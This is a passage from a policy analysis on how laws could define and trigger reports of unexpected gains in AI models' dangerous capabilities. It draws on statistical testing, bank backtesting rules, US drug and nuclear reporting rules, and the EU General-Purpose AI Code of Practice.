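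Suppose a model scored 30% at release and now scores 37%. If each test had 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the rise is about 1.5 standard errors, and an unchanged model would show a rise that large about 7% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the same rise is 3.3 standard errors, which an unchanged model would show less than once in 2,000 comparisons. A margin of 5 points would be reasonable for the larger test but would produce many false reports from the smaller one.

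These figures assume that the tasks are unrelated. If several tasks involve the same simulated network, a model that understands the network may pass all of them, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. If both tests use the same tasks, testers can reduce the error by comparing results task by task, which removes some of the variation caused by task difficulty. They can also run each task several times. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

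Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false positive. A test of that size is feasible with multiple-choice questions but expensive with cyberattacks that would take a human expert a day. For long tasks, a law will probably have to allow a wider margin or require more repetitions, which would add to the cost.

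The drafters also have to decide whether the score represents performance on a particular set of tasks or a broader ability. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they depend on which questions happened to be in the test. NIST found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A law about the ability to attack power stations needs the broader measure because the test will not include real power stations.

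If a law required a report only when a gain was statistically significant, meaning too large to be a likely result of chance, a developer could avoid reports by testing on fewer tasks, even without deliberately choosing weak tests. Suppose a model improves from 30% to 45% on 50 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points. The result is not significant, so the developer would not have to report it, even though the true gain could be 30 points. With 1,000 tasks, the same rise would be highly significant.

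A better rule would make the developer show that any excess over the baseline is probably smaller than the margin. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach, called equivalence testing, for studies of dangerous capabilities. It argues that a non-significant result is not evidence of safety, and that researchers should instead test whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. If the margin were 12 points, the rise from 30% to 37% on 200 tasks would not pass, because at the usual 5% error rate the data could not rule out a gain of nearly 15 points. On 1,000 tasks the upper limit would be about 10.5 points, and the developer would not have to report. A developer with an inconclusive result could report it or run more tests, so the law would need to limit the time allowed for testing.

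### Many measures, many false alarms

A general-purpose model needs tests in many subjects, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs 50 independent tests on a model that has not changed, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. On average, two or three tests would give false alarms. In practice, many of the tests would overlap, so the chance of at least one would be lower than 92% but still high.

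Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the same problem affected research on emergence. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks with about 40 possible metrics each, and researchers tested about ten model families on it. With tens of thousands of combinations, some would probably show a sudden jump by chance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of measures. With 50 measures, each could have only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which would keep the overall chance to at most 5%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers less strict corrections and applies them to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

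Strict corrections make real gains harder to find. A test large enough to detect a given gain 80% of the time at a 5% error rate would detect it only about 30% of the time at 0.1%. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this the wrong trade-off for safety research, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend lenient corrections and want researchers to publish both the corrected and uncorrected results.

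A reporting law could instead require a second test, with new tasks, of any measure that raises an alarm. If the second test also has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false report across the 50 measures falls from 92% to about 12%. The developer would normally have to repeat only a few measures. However, the law would miss more real gains. If each test detects a real gain 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, the law could require a provisional report after the first alarm and let the developer withdraw it if the second test does not show a gain.

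### How bank regulators count misses

Banking regulators already have a rule that compares results with forecasts and attaches consequences to the misses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day the bank's model produces a loss figure that actual losses should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, about a year, the bank counts the days when its losses exceeded that day's figure, which are called exceptions. An accurate model should produce two or three a year.

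| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in the capital calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | The results do not suggest a problem |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | The model may be inaccurate |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | The model is almost certainly inaccurate |

The Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The rulebook of Bahrain's central bank includes one version, *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, which uses the same 250 days and 99% forecasts but calls the middle zone yellow.

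The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. A single cut-off at five exceptions in a year would reject 10.8% of accurate models. A cut-off at seven would reject only 1.4%, but it would also accept 37.5% of models whose forecasts are exceeded by losses on 3% of days instead of the intended 1%. Since no single cut-off avoids both errors, the amber zone lets supervisors ask for more information before they act.

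Several details would suit a law on AI. Banks must document and explain every exception. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce the forecast or the result for it, so a bank cannot avoid exceptions by losing data. Banks calculate each day's result twice, once with the trades they actually made and once as if their holdings had not changed since the previous evening, and the higher number of exceptions counts. An AI developer could similarly run each test twice. Running it with the tools and token budget used at release would show whether the model itself had changed, and running it with those now available to users would show what people could now do with the model.

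The Basel rule has no separate margin because its forecast is an upper limit rather than a best guess. A developer could also state its forecast as a limit, for instance that the model has only a 1% chance of scoring above 45% by June. Any score above 45% would then be a miss, and the law would need no separate margin.

The main difficulty in applying the rule to AI is the small number of comparisons. A bank gets a new one every trading day, whereas a developer might make 20 in a year. The Committee's guidance explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes. With 20 comparisons, amber would begin at one miss and red at three. If a developer's 99% limits actually held only 95% of the time, it would reach the red zone in about 8% of years, whereas a bank with equally poor forecasts would reach it in about 80%. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but a model that is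 unexpectedly good at one kind of hacking will probably be unexpectedly good at others.

Counting misses is therefore a slow way to find out whether a developer forecasts well. It also can't replace reports of individual gains, because a single miss could mean that a model can help design a pathogen. A law could require a report of every miss above the floor and use the running total for other decisions, such as whether a developer may keep relying on its own forecasts. Bank supervisors can similarly stop a bank in the red zone from using its model.

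Banks also have a reason not to exaggerate their forecasts, because a bank that forecasts very large losses will have few exceptions but will generally have to hold more capital. An AI developer that forecasts enormous gains would avoid reports without any such drawback, unless the law attached some burden to the forecast itself.

### Relative margins, absolute margins and floors

A margin can be a proportion of the expected score or a fixed number of points. The two can give opposite answers, as these three results show:

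| Expected score | Observed score | Relative margin: more than 50% above expected | Absolute margin: more than 10 points above expected | Relative margin with a floor of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Report | No report | No report |
| 10% | 25% | Report | Report | Report |
| 60% | 85% | No report | Report | No report |

A relative margin is sensitive when scores are low, which gives early warning, but a single lucky success can double a very low score. Adding a floor removes the smallest cases. When scores are high, a relative margin can be impossible to exceed, because a model expected to score 70% cannot do 50% better. The last result in the table is also more serious than the percentages suggest, since the model's failure rate fell from 40% to 15%.

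A technical standard could avoid part of this problem by comparing odds, the number of successes for each failure. In all three cases in the table, the odds are at least three times as high as expected. In the earlier rise from 30% to 37%, they are only 1.4 times as high. A rule that required a report when the odds were twice as high as expected would treat low and high scores more evenly, although it would still need a floor and enough tasks to exclude noise. For tests that measure the length of task a model can complete, a multiple works well because hours have no upper limit. A standard could require a report when the observed time horizon is more than twice the expected one.

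The floor should refer to an ability that matters outside the test. A legislator may not know what a score of 20% on a cyber benchmark means, but can understand what it means for a model to break into a typical company network without human help. Experts would have to determine which score corresponds to that ability, and revise the score when the test or the networks changed.

### Uplift ratios

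A law can also measure seriousness by how much a model helps people do something harmful. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the "harmful capability uplift ratio", *U* = *HAI* / *H*. *H* is how well people perform with ordinary tools such as search engines, and *HAI* is how well they perform with those tools plus the AI model. If 4% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 20% complete it with the model, the ratio is 5.

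Experiments would use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Testing the AI alone shows whether people contribute anything or only pass on the model's answer. They suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would cause concern, and they want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it.

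A number like this could help define "materially" in the AI Incident Reporting Act's weapons clause, but the ratio alone can mislead. If 1 in 100 people succeed without the model and 5 in 100 with it, the ratio is 5, but one more success without the model would halve it. And if more than 20% of experienced hackers already succeed at a task, no model can raise their success rate fivefold, so a law that used only this ratio could never cover help given to them.

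If nobody succeeds without the model, *H* is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the task is impossible for unaided novices, but a small study cannot establish that it is. When none of 20 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. One success among 20 people with the model would make the ratio infinite but give almost no evidence that the model helped. A law should therefore also require a minimum number of participants and a minimum absolute difference between the groups.

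Uplift fits the second half of the reporting formula better than the first. A high ratio shows that a capability is serious, but it shows that the capability was unexpected only if there is an earlier prediction to compare it with. Studies with human subjects can also take months, far longer than any reporting deadline in current law. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier studies to estimate uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and running new human trials as spot checks or when the estimate passes a set limit. Under a reporting law, the estimate could trigger the report, and a later trial could confirm or correct it.

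### Reporting well before halting

Some safety rules also set a level of capability at which a developer must stop training a model or withdraw it. The reporting threshold should be much lower. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls for a "significant buffer" between the two, and for very cautious reporting thresholds while the science of testing is immature. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, while an unnecessary halt could cost a company a great deal of money and deprive its customers of a useful product. It is therefore reasonable to require weaker evidence for a report than for a halt.

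The size of the buffer should depend on how far a test might underestimate the model. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget raised the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Suppose a law required a halt at 14 hours and a report at 7. A developer testing with the smaller budget would measure 2 hours and report nothing, even though the model would reach the halting threshold with the larger one. To prevent this, the law would have to set the reporting threshold at 2 hours or lower, or require the larger budget in tests. The buffer also has to allow for any further gains before the next test and for the time the authorities need to respond.

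A low threshold could bring regulators more reports than they can handle, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with narrow criteria. The two-part formula reduces this risk. Lowering the floor brings more capabilities within the law, but developers still report only the results that exceed the baseline by more than the margin. If regulators still received too many reports, they could raise the margin for less dangerous subjects without changing the floor.

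Any numbers the authorities choose will go out of date as models reach the maximum scores on existing tests and ordinary software becomes harder or easier to attack. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as adjust its threshold. A legislature could put the formula in the statute and leave the tests, margins and floors to a regulator, which could revise them without a new law.

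## Tests before release as the baseline

The expected result *E* can come from the safety file that a developer writes when it releases a model. A gain is then unexpected if the file does not record it. The developer doesn't have to forecast anything, and a regulator can compare a later test with the dated file. US drug regulators have defined "unexpected" in much the same way since at least 2001, and US nuclear regulators have a related rule for reactors.

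### How drug law defines "unexpected"

A company that tests a new drug on people in the United States must report dangerous reactions to the Food and Drug Administration. The rule, *IND safety reporting* (21 CFR 312.32), is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An IND is an investigational new drug.

The rule relies on the investigator brochure, in which the company tells the doctors running the trial what it knows about the drug. An adverse event is unexpected if it does not appear in the brochure, or "is not listed at the specificity or severity that has been observed". For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes, hepatic necrosis (the death of liver tissue) is unexpected because it is more severe. If the brochure mentions only strokes in general, a stroke caused by a travelling blood clot is unexpected because it is more specific.

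A reaction counts as unexpected unless the brochure mentions it as occurring with this particular drug. Describing it as common to that class of drugs, or as likely given the drug's chemistry, is not enough. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) had a similar rule in older wording. A company that correctly predicted a reaction therefore still has to report the first case, so "unexpected" in drug law means something close to "unrecorded". Under an AI law with the same definition, a developer could not avoid a report by pointing to a sentence in its file about what large models in general might do.

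The company must report a serious and unexpected reaction if evidence suggests that the drug caused it. Serious reactions include those that cause death, a stay in hospital, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. This rule has the same structure as the two-part formula, with seriousness as the floor. For serious reactions that the brochure already lists, a separate clause requires the company to report any "clinically important increase" over the listed rate, though the rule gives no number for "clinically important".

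The usual deadline is 15 calendar days after the company determines that the information qualifies. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, the deadline is 7 calendar days after the company first receives the information. A company can postpone the 15-day deadline by taking longer to decide whether the information qualifies, although the rule requires it to investigate promptly. It can't postpone the 7-day deadline this way, so an AI law could sensibly start the deadline at first receipt for the most dangerous capabilities.

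Drug companies must also report laboratory and animal findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no patient has been hurt. They must review safety information from any source, including unpublished papers. A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm. These rules would need little change to apply to AI.

Drug law also suggests that the discovery of an old ability should count as a gain. A drug's molecule is the same in its third trial as in its first, so a newly reported reaction usually comes from a product that has not changed. The company must report it anyway, because doctors have been relying on an incomplete brochure to treat patients.

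### The nuclear duty to report an unanalysed condition

*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) requires operators of US nuclear reactors to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours if a plant is "in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The rule covers conditions that occurred within three years before their discovery, even if they have since ended. While an event continues, operators must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood".

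A condition that has never been recorded at a nuclear plant may still have been analysed. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (2024) give the example of voids, such as gas pockets, that could stop heat from leaving the reactor core. The operator must report them unless an earlier analysis found that such an accumulation did not matter for safety. Drug law has no such exception, because a reaction that the company analysed but never observed is still unexpected.

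Read literally, "unanalyzed condition" would cover trivial events. At any moment a plant may have several safety components out of service for maintenance, and nobody may have analysed that exact combination. The NRC therefore excludes minor variations and most problems with single pieces of equipment, and lets operators use engineering judgement. Operators once had a broader duty to report any condition outside the plant's "design basis". NRC staff proposed deleting that duty because it sometimes produced reports of little safety significance, and it is no longer in the rule. An AI law that required a report of every unrecorded ability, with no minimum threshold for significance, would have the same problem.

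The guidelines also describe a case with a numerical baseline, under a companion clause on serious damage to safety barriers. Radiation readings at one reactor had led to projections of 6 to 12 failed fuel rods. After shutdown, inspectors found about 300. The event was reportable because there were more failures than anticipated and they were unusually widespread.

The reactor rule does not specify which analysis counts, but a newer rule for advanced reactors, also in the eCFR, refers to a condition "not analyzed under § 53.450". That wording leaves less room to argue about whether an overlooked memo was an analysis. An AI law should likewise name the document that serves as the baseline.

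The NRC has also had to decide when an operator "discovers" a condition. If the operator can't readily tell whether a condition is reportable, the eight hours start only when it completes the evaluation that confirms the problem. Earlier deadlines had led operators to send notifications and then retract them. In one case, tests suggested 12 possible fuel leaks besides the 4 confirmed ones, but further analysis found no additional failures, and the event was not reportable.

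AI developers need similar time to check whether a surprising score came from a software bug. But an operator or developer could spend months on the check. The NRC asks only that the effort match the issue's potential safety significance, but an AI law could set a maximum number of days.

In *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), NRC staff sought approval for a proposal to remove some non-emergency reporting requirements. In July 2026, the rule still required plants to report unanalysed conditions.

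### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The closest AI equivalent is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the text of the safety chapter.

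Measure 3.2 requires signatories to test their models for each systemic risk. The tests must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", which a fixed set of questions may miss. But the Code doesn't define "unexpected" or state how much open-ended testing is enough. For formal evaluations, it gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time.

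The developer then records its findings in the Model Report, which it gives to the EU AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, how the developer scored each test, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These details make the report a reasonable counterpart to the investigator brochure, and more detailed than the published summaries that New York's amended law requires.

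Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer might write, for example, that its justification depends on the model being unable to carry out cyberattacks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Regulators could then compare later results with that limit. The report can't describe conditions that the developer was unable to foresee, so the Code needs other grounds for revising it.

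Measure 7.6 supplies them. Signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools and resources have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
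- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, cast doubt on whether its tests reflect real use, or materially improve the methods of testing.

The final example covers discoveries about an unchanged model. If a better test shows that a released model could always help design a pathogen, the developer can't decline to update the report by arguing that the model hasn't changed.

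The Code resembles the nuclear rule more than the drug rule, because an unrecorded ability matters only if it undermines the safety case. Suppose a developer has tested its model only on two-hour cyberattacks but designed its safeguards on the assumption that the model could manage ten-hour ones. If a later test showed that the model could manage eight-hour attacks, the safety case would still hold, so the Code would probably not require an update. A rule modelled on drug law would require a report, which would give regulators more information about surprises but also produce more reports that call for no action. The Code avoids many of those reports but relies on each developer to judge whether its own safety case still holds.

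Updating the Model Report is a separate duty from reporting a serious incident. Commitment 9 of the Code requires developers to submit an initial incident report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harms. These deadlines apply only after an incident has occurred. If a developer discovers that its model could shut down a power grid, the relevant duty is to update the Model Report.

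That duty has a looser deadline. A developer should complete an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds, then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has the company's internal approvals, so the five days do not limit the time between discovery and report. The AI Office may also accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the signatory acts in good faith and sends an interim report without delay. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update must finish the update before making the change available.

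The Code neither defines "materially" in its glossary nor sets a number for it. Two developers whose models went from two-hour to five-hour attacks could disagree in good faith about whether the change was material. Nuclear regulators had a similar problem with a proposed rule on damaged components. They defined "significantly degraded" with several examples (Federal Register, 2000), but commenters opposed the reporting requirement.

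A developer can partly solve the problem by writing its Measure 7.2 conditions as numbers. If the Model Report gives eight hours as the limit, a ten-hour result meets a listed condition, which leaves little need to argue about whether the change was material. The Code does not require numerical conditions, but it does require measurable risk tiers for the main dangers, and a developer could use those as its conditions.

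### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a developer can skip some of the Code's requirements if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older model that qualifies as a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment with acceptable results. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

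For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions. The developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. There must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

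A qualifying model does not need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the Model Report. This resembles the waiver in Illinois's SB 3444, which depends on what a developer reasonably foresees. The Code's version is safer because it also requires test scores to support the developer's belief.

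Light benchmarks are the weak point. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a large inference budget. A new model could therefore match the reference model on a short test and far exceed it on a long cyberattack. The Code tells developers to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error but does not specify the token budget for the comparison.

The Code also does not clearly rule out a chain of small, untested changes, which SB 3444 prevents. A model that qualified as similarly safe might itself become the reference for the next one.

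If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a reference model, the model may lose its status as a reference. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped on the newer model. Six months is long compared with the 7 or 15 days in drug law, and the delay matters because the newer model may well have the same ability.

### Abilities that nobody tested

A safety file cannot list everything a general-purpose model can do, so the law must specify how to treat a capability the file omits. If the law requires a comparison with a recorded score, a developer that never tested its model's ability to attack industrial equipment would have no score to compare against, and so no gain to report.

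Drug law avoids this by treating an unlisted reaction as unexpected. A law on AI models could do the same by setting *E* to zero in the reporting formula for any ability the developer did not test. The developer would then have to report the first result above both the margin and the floor, even if rival models had shown the same ability for years. The floor matters more here than elsewhere because it is the main protection against reports about ordinary skills that the developer neglected to measure.

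Missing entries have been common. CSET cited a mid-2025 review in which fewer than half of the AI companies studied reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply. Signatories of the Code must now always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A Model Report with no entry for one of these would probably breach the Code, but a missing entry for another risk may be lawful.

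The file should also distinguish "not tested" from "tested and not found". If a small test found nothing, a later success is weak evidence that the model has changed, though it might still be a discovery worth reporting.

Specificity is harder to judge for AI than for drugs. Doctors agree that hepatic necrosis is worse than hepatitis, but testers have few shared scales for AI abilities. An entry such as "can assist with cyberattacks" should not cover a model that can take over a water-treatment plant without human help. To prevent that, the law or a technical standard would need to list capabilities, with levels for each. Time horizons provide such a scale for some cyber tasks, but manipulation has no equally simple one.

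### How far release tests can underestimate a model

Even a recorded score may be much lower than the model's real ability. In AISI's tests of narrow cyber tasks, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. On software-engineering benchmarks, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On a benchmark of maths and academic questions, performance rose by about 22% as the budget increased to 5 million tokens.

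A model can also fail a test only because its token budget is too low. AISI has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A release test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded any of these models as unable to complete the attack, however capable it was.

A fixed token budget limits a model most on the hardest tasks, because the tokens a model needs rise with the time a human would need. According to AISI, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. The relationship varies widely between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering. But if it holds, a release test with a small token budget is least reliable for the long attacks that would worry a regulator most.

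This problem was smaller in older tests. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped, because many models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that more recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in testing. A testing method that was adequate in mid-2025 could therefore seriously underestimate a model released a year later. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports that each tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by roughly the same amount.

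The software around a model also affects how well it performs. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) used three copies of the same small model: one to do the task, one to summarise progress and one to correct mistakes. This roughly doubled the model's score on AppWorld, a test of multi-step computer tasks, to 8.9%, without further training. The gain was only a few percentage points, in a model far weaker than a frontier model, but anyone with one ordinary graphics card could have produced it.

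The effect of better software can be hard to separate from the effect of more computing. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with four versions of the surrounding software. The versions that scored higher also cost more to run. Extra inference may have caused the improvement, but a more successful agent also gets further into a puzzle and so has more work to do. A safety file should therefore record both the software and the budget. *Frontier Lag* argues that a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

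Testers could record a curve of scores at several budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound on the model's ability. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may only reflect a time limit or a cap on steps. The file needs to list those restrictions too.

The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could achieve. This standard is sensible, but companies may find it hard to show that they have met it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 50% on this point to a company framework that named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use as its methods, because the framework did not show that these would match an attacker's efforts. As tokens become cheaper, a test that met the standard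 at release may not meet it a year later.

An average score can also mislead, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends measuring the best performance an agent can achieve, with human help to get past incidental obstacles such as website puzzles that block bots. The best result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If the release test stopped at 10 attempts, a success in a later test of 100 would look like a new ability.

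Release tests can overestimate a model too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that benchmark tasks resemble those developers use in training, so high scores may not carry over to messier work. An inflated release score makes *E* too high. If the model later became much better at real attacks, its benchmark score might barely rise, and the developer would have nothing to report.

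The main objection to counting a better test as grounds for a report is that one improvement in testing could require reports on dozens of unchanged models. That would burden developers, and regulators might mistake the reports for a sudden advance in AI. But if the new test shows that all those models are more dangerous than their files indicate, their safeguards may all be inadequate. The double testing modelled on the Basel rule would limit the confusion, as long as each report stated whether the model or the testing method had changed.

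### A file entry and a later result

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and an outside evaluator tests it again in October. The law requires a report if the model's time horizon on cyber tasks is more than twice the recorded figure, *E*, and longer than four hours. If an ability has no recorded figure, *E* is zero. The developer also states in its Model Report that its safety justification would fail if the model could carry out attacks that would take an expert more than eight hours.

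| Measure | Safety file, January | New test, October |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon with 2.5 million tokens per task | 2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Time horizon with 50 million tokens per task | Not tested | 14 hours |
| Steps completed in a seven-step attack on industrial equipment | Not tested | 5 |
| Model version | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The result with the smaller budget is almost the same as in January, which is consistent with the model not having changed. The 14-hour result requires a report either way the law makes the comparison. If the law compares it with the two-hour entry, the result is seven times as high. If the law compares only tests with the same budget, there is no earlier entry, so *E* is zero and the result exceeds the four-hour floor. Under the Code, the developer would have to update its Model Report, because 14 hours exceeds its own eight-hour limit.

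The developer must report the industrial result if its floor is four steps. If the law covers only complete attacks, the developer need not report it, although a model that completes five of seven steps is worth testing again with a larger budget.

If the developer had used 50 million tokens in January, it would have recorded 14 hours, and the October result would not have been a gain. The developer would also have learned before release that its safety justification did not hold. Instead, users had access for nine months to a model whose safeguards were designed for much shorter attacks.

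After the report, 14 hours becomes the new baseline. Suppose an update then raises the time horizon to 20 hours at the same budget, and another raises it to 30. Neither update doubles the previous result, so if the baseline rose with every test, the developer could keep making such updates without ever having to report again. The law should therefore keep the baseline at 14 hours until the next report. The 30-hour result would then require a report because it is more than double the baseline.

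## The developer's own prediction as the baseline

The developer in that example may have planned both updates in January and expected them to raise the time horizon to 30 hours. A baseline of release tests does not reflect such plans, so it treats expected and unexpected gains alike. The second baseline separates them by requiring the developer to file a forecast and report any later result above the forecast range.

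If the developer had forecast a time horizon of 12 to 24 hours by December, the update to 20 hours would need no report, but the update to 30 would. The regulator would learn from that report that the developer had misjudged its own model, something a comparison with release tests wouldn't reveal. A result below the range is also a forecasting error, but it poses no danger, so the law need not require a report.

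### Forecasts that the Code of Practice already requires

Each signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages risk across all its models. Under Measure 1.1, for each risk that the company divides into tiers, the framework must include an estimate of when the company reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and the company must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

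A tier is a measurable level of capability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, includes a section for estimates of when models will reach each tier. In its sample cyber tier, a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company might estimate an 80% chance that one of its models will first pass that level between March and December 2027, and a 5% chance that one will pass it earlier. If a test in January 2027 showed that a model had already passed it, the result would be unexpected according to the company's own filing.

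The filing rules suit a reporting law because they let the AI Office establish what a company expected at any given time. The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. Every update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

However, the estimate covers only the company's first model to pass each tier. If the company's flagship model has already passed a tier and a customer finds that a much cheaper model has passed it too, no estimate applies to the cheaper model. The estimate also doesn't cover gains within a tier. A model could go from two-hour cyberattacks to five-hour ones and still remain below an eight-hour tier.

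Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe in each Model Report, in general terms, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies. A sentence such as "we expect stronger performance on coding tasks" might satisfy this requirement, but almost no test result could contradict that prediction. The description also concerns future versions, so it need not predict what someone might discover in the current one.

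The Code treats these forecasts as background information. According to one of its recitals, what companies tell the AI Office about future developments is subject to change. No measure requires a report merely because a forecast was wrong. Measure 4.1 comes closest to attaching a consequence. It requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must take into account uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose earlier estimates were too low should therefore use a larger margin.

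The public may never see the forecasts. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information, which could easily include the expected abilities of an unreleased model. OpenAI has outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), and Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework under California's SB 53. But neither the Code nor SB 53 expressly requires a company to publish a numerical forecast of its models' capabilities, so outside the companies, the AI Office is best placed to check whether the forecasts come true.

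When the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed forecasting at its third meeting, participants considered combining estimates from different companies into an industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The Code allows companies to draw on such shared estimates, but they would make a poor baseline for an individual developer. If every company filed the industry average, a wrong forecast would reveal little about whether a particular company understood its own model.

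### Changes "not foreseen or planned"

The AI Act also refers to what a company foresaw. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system after release that was "not foreseen or planned" in the provider's initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, meets the Act's requirements. A high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new assessment.

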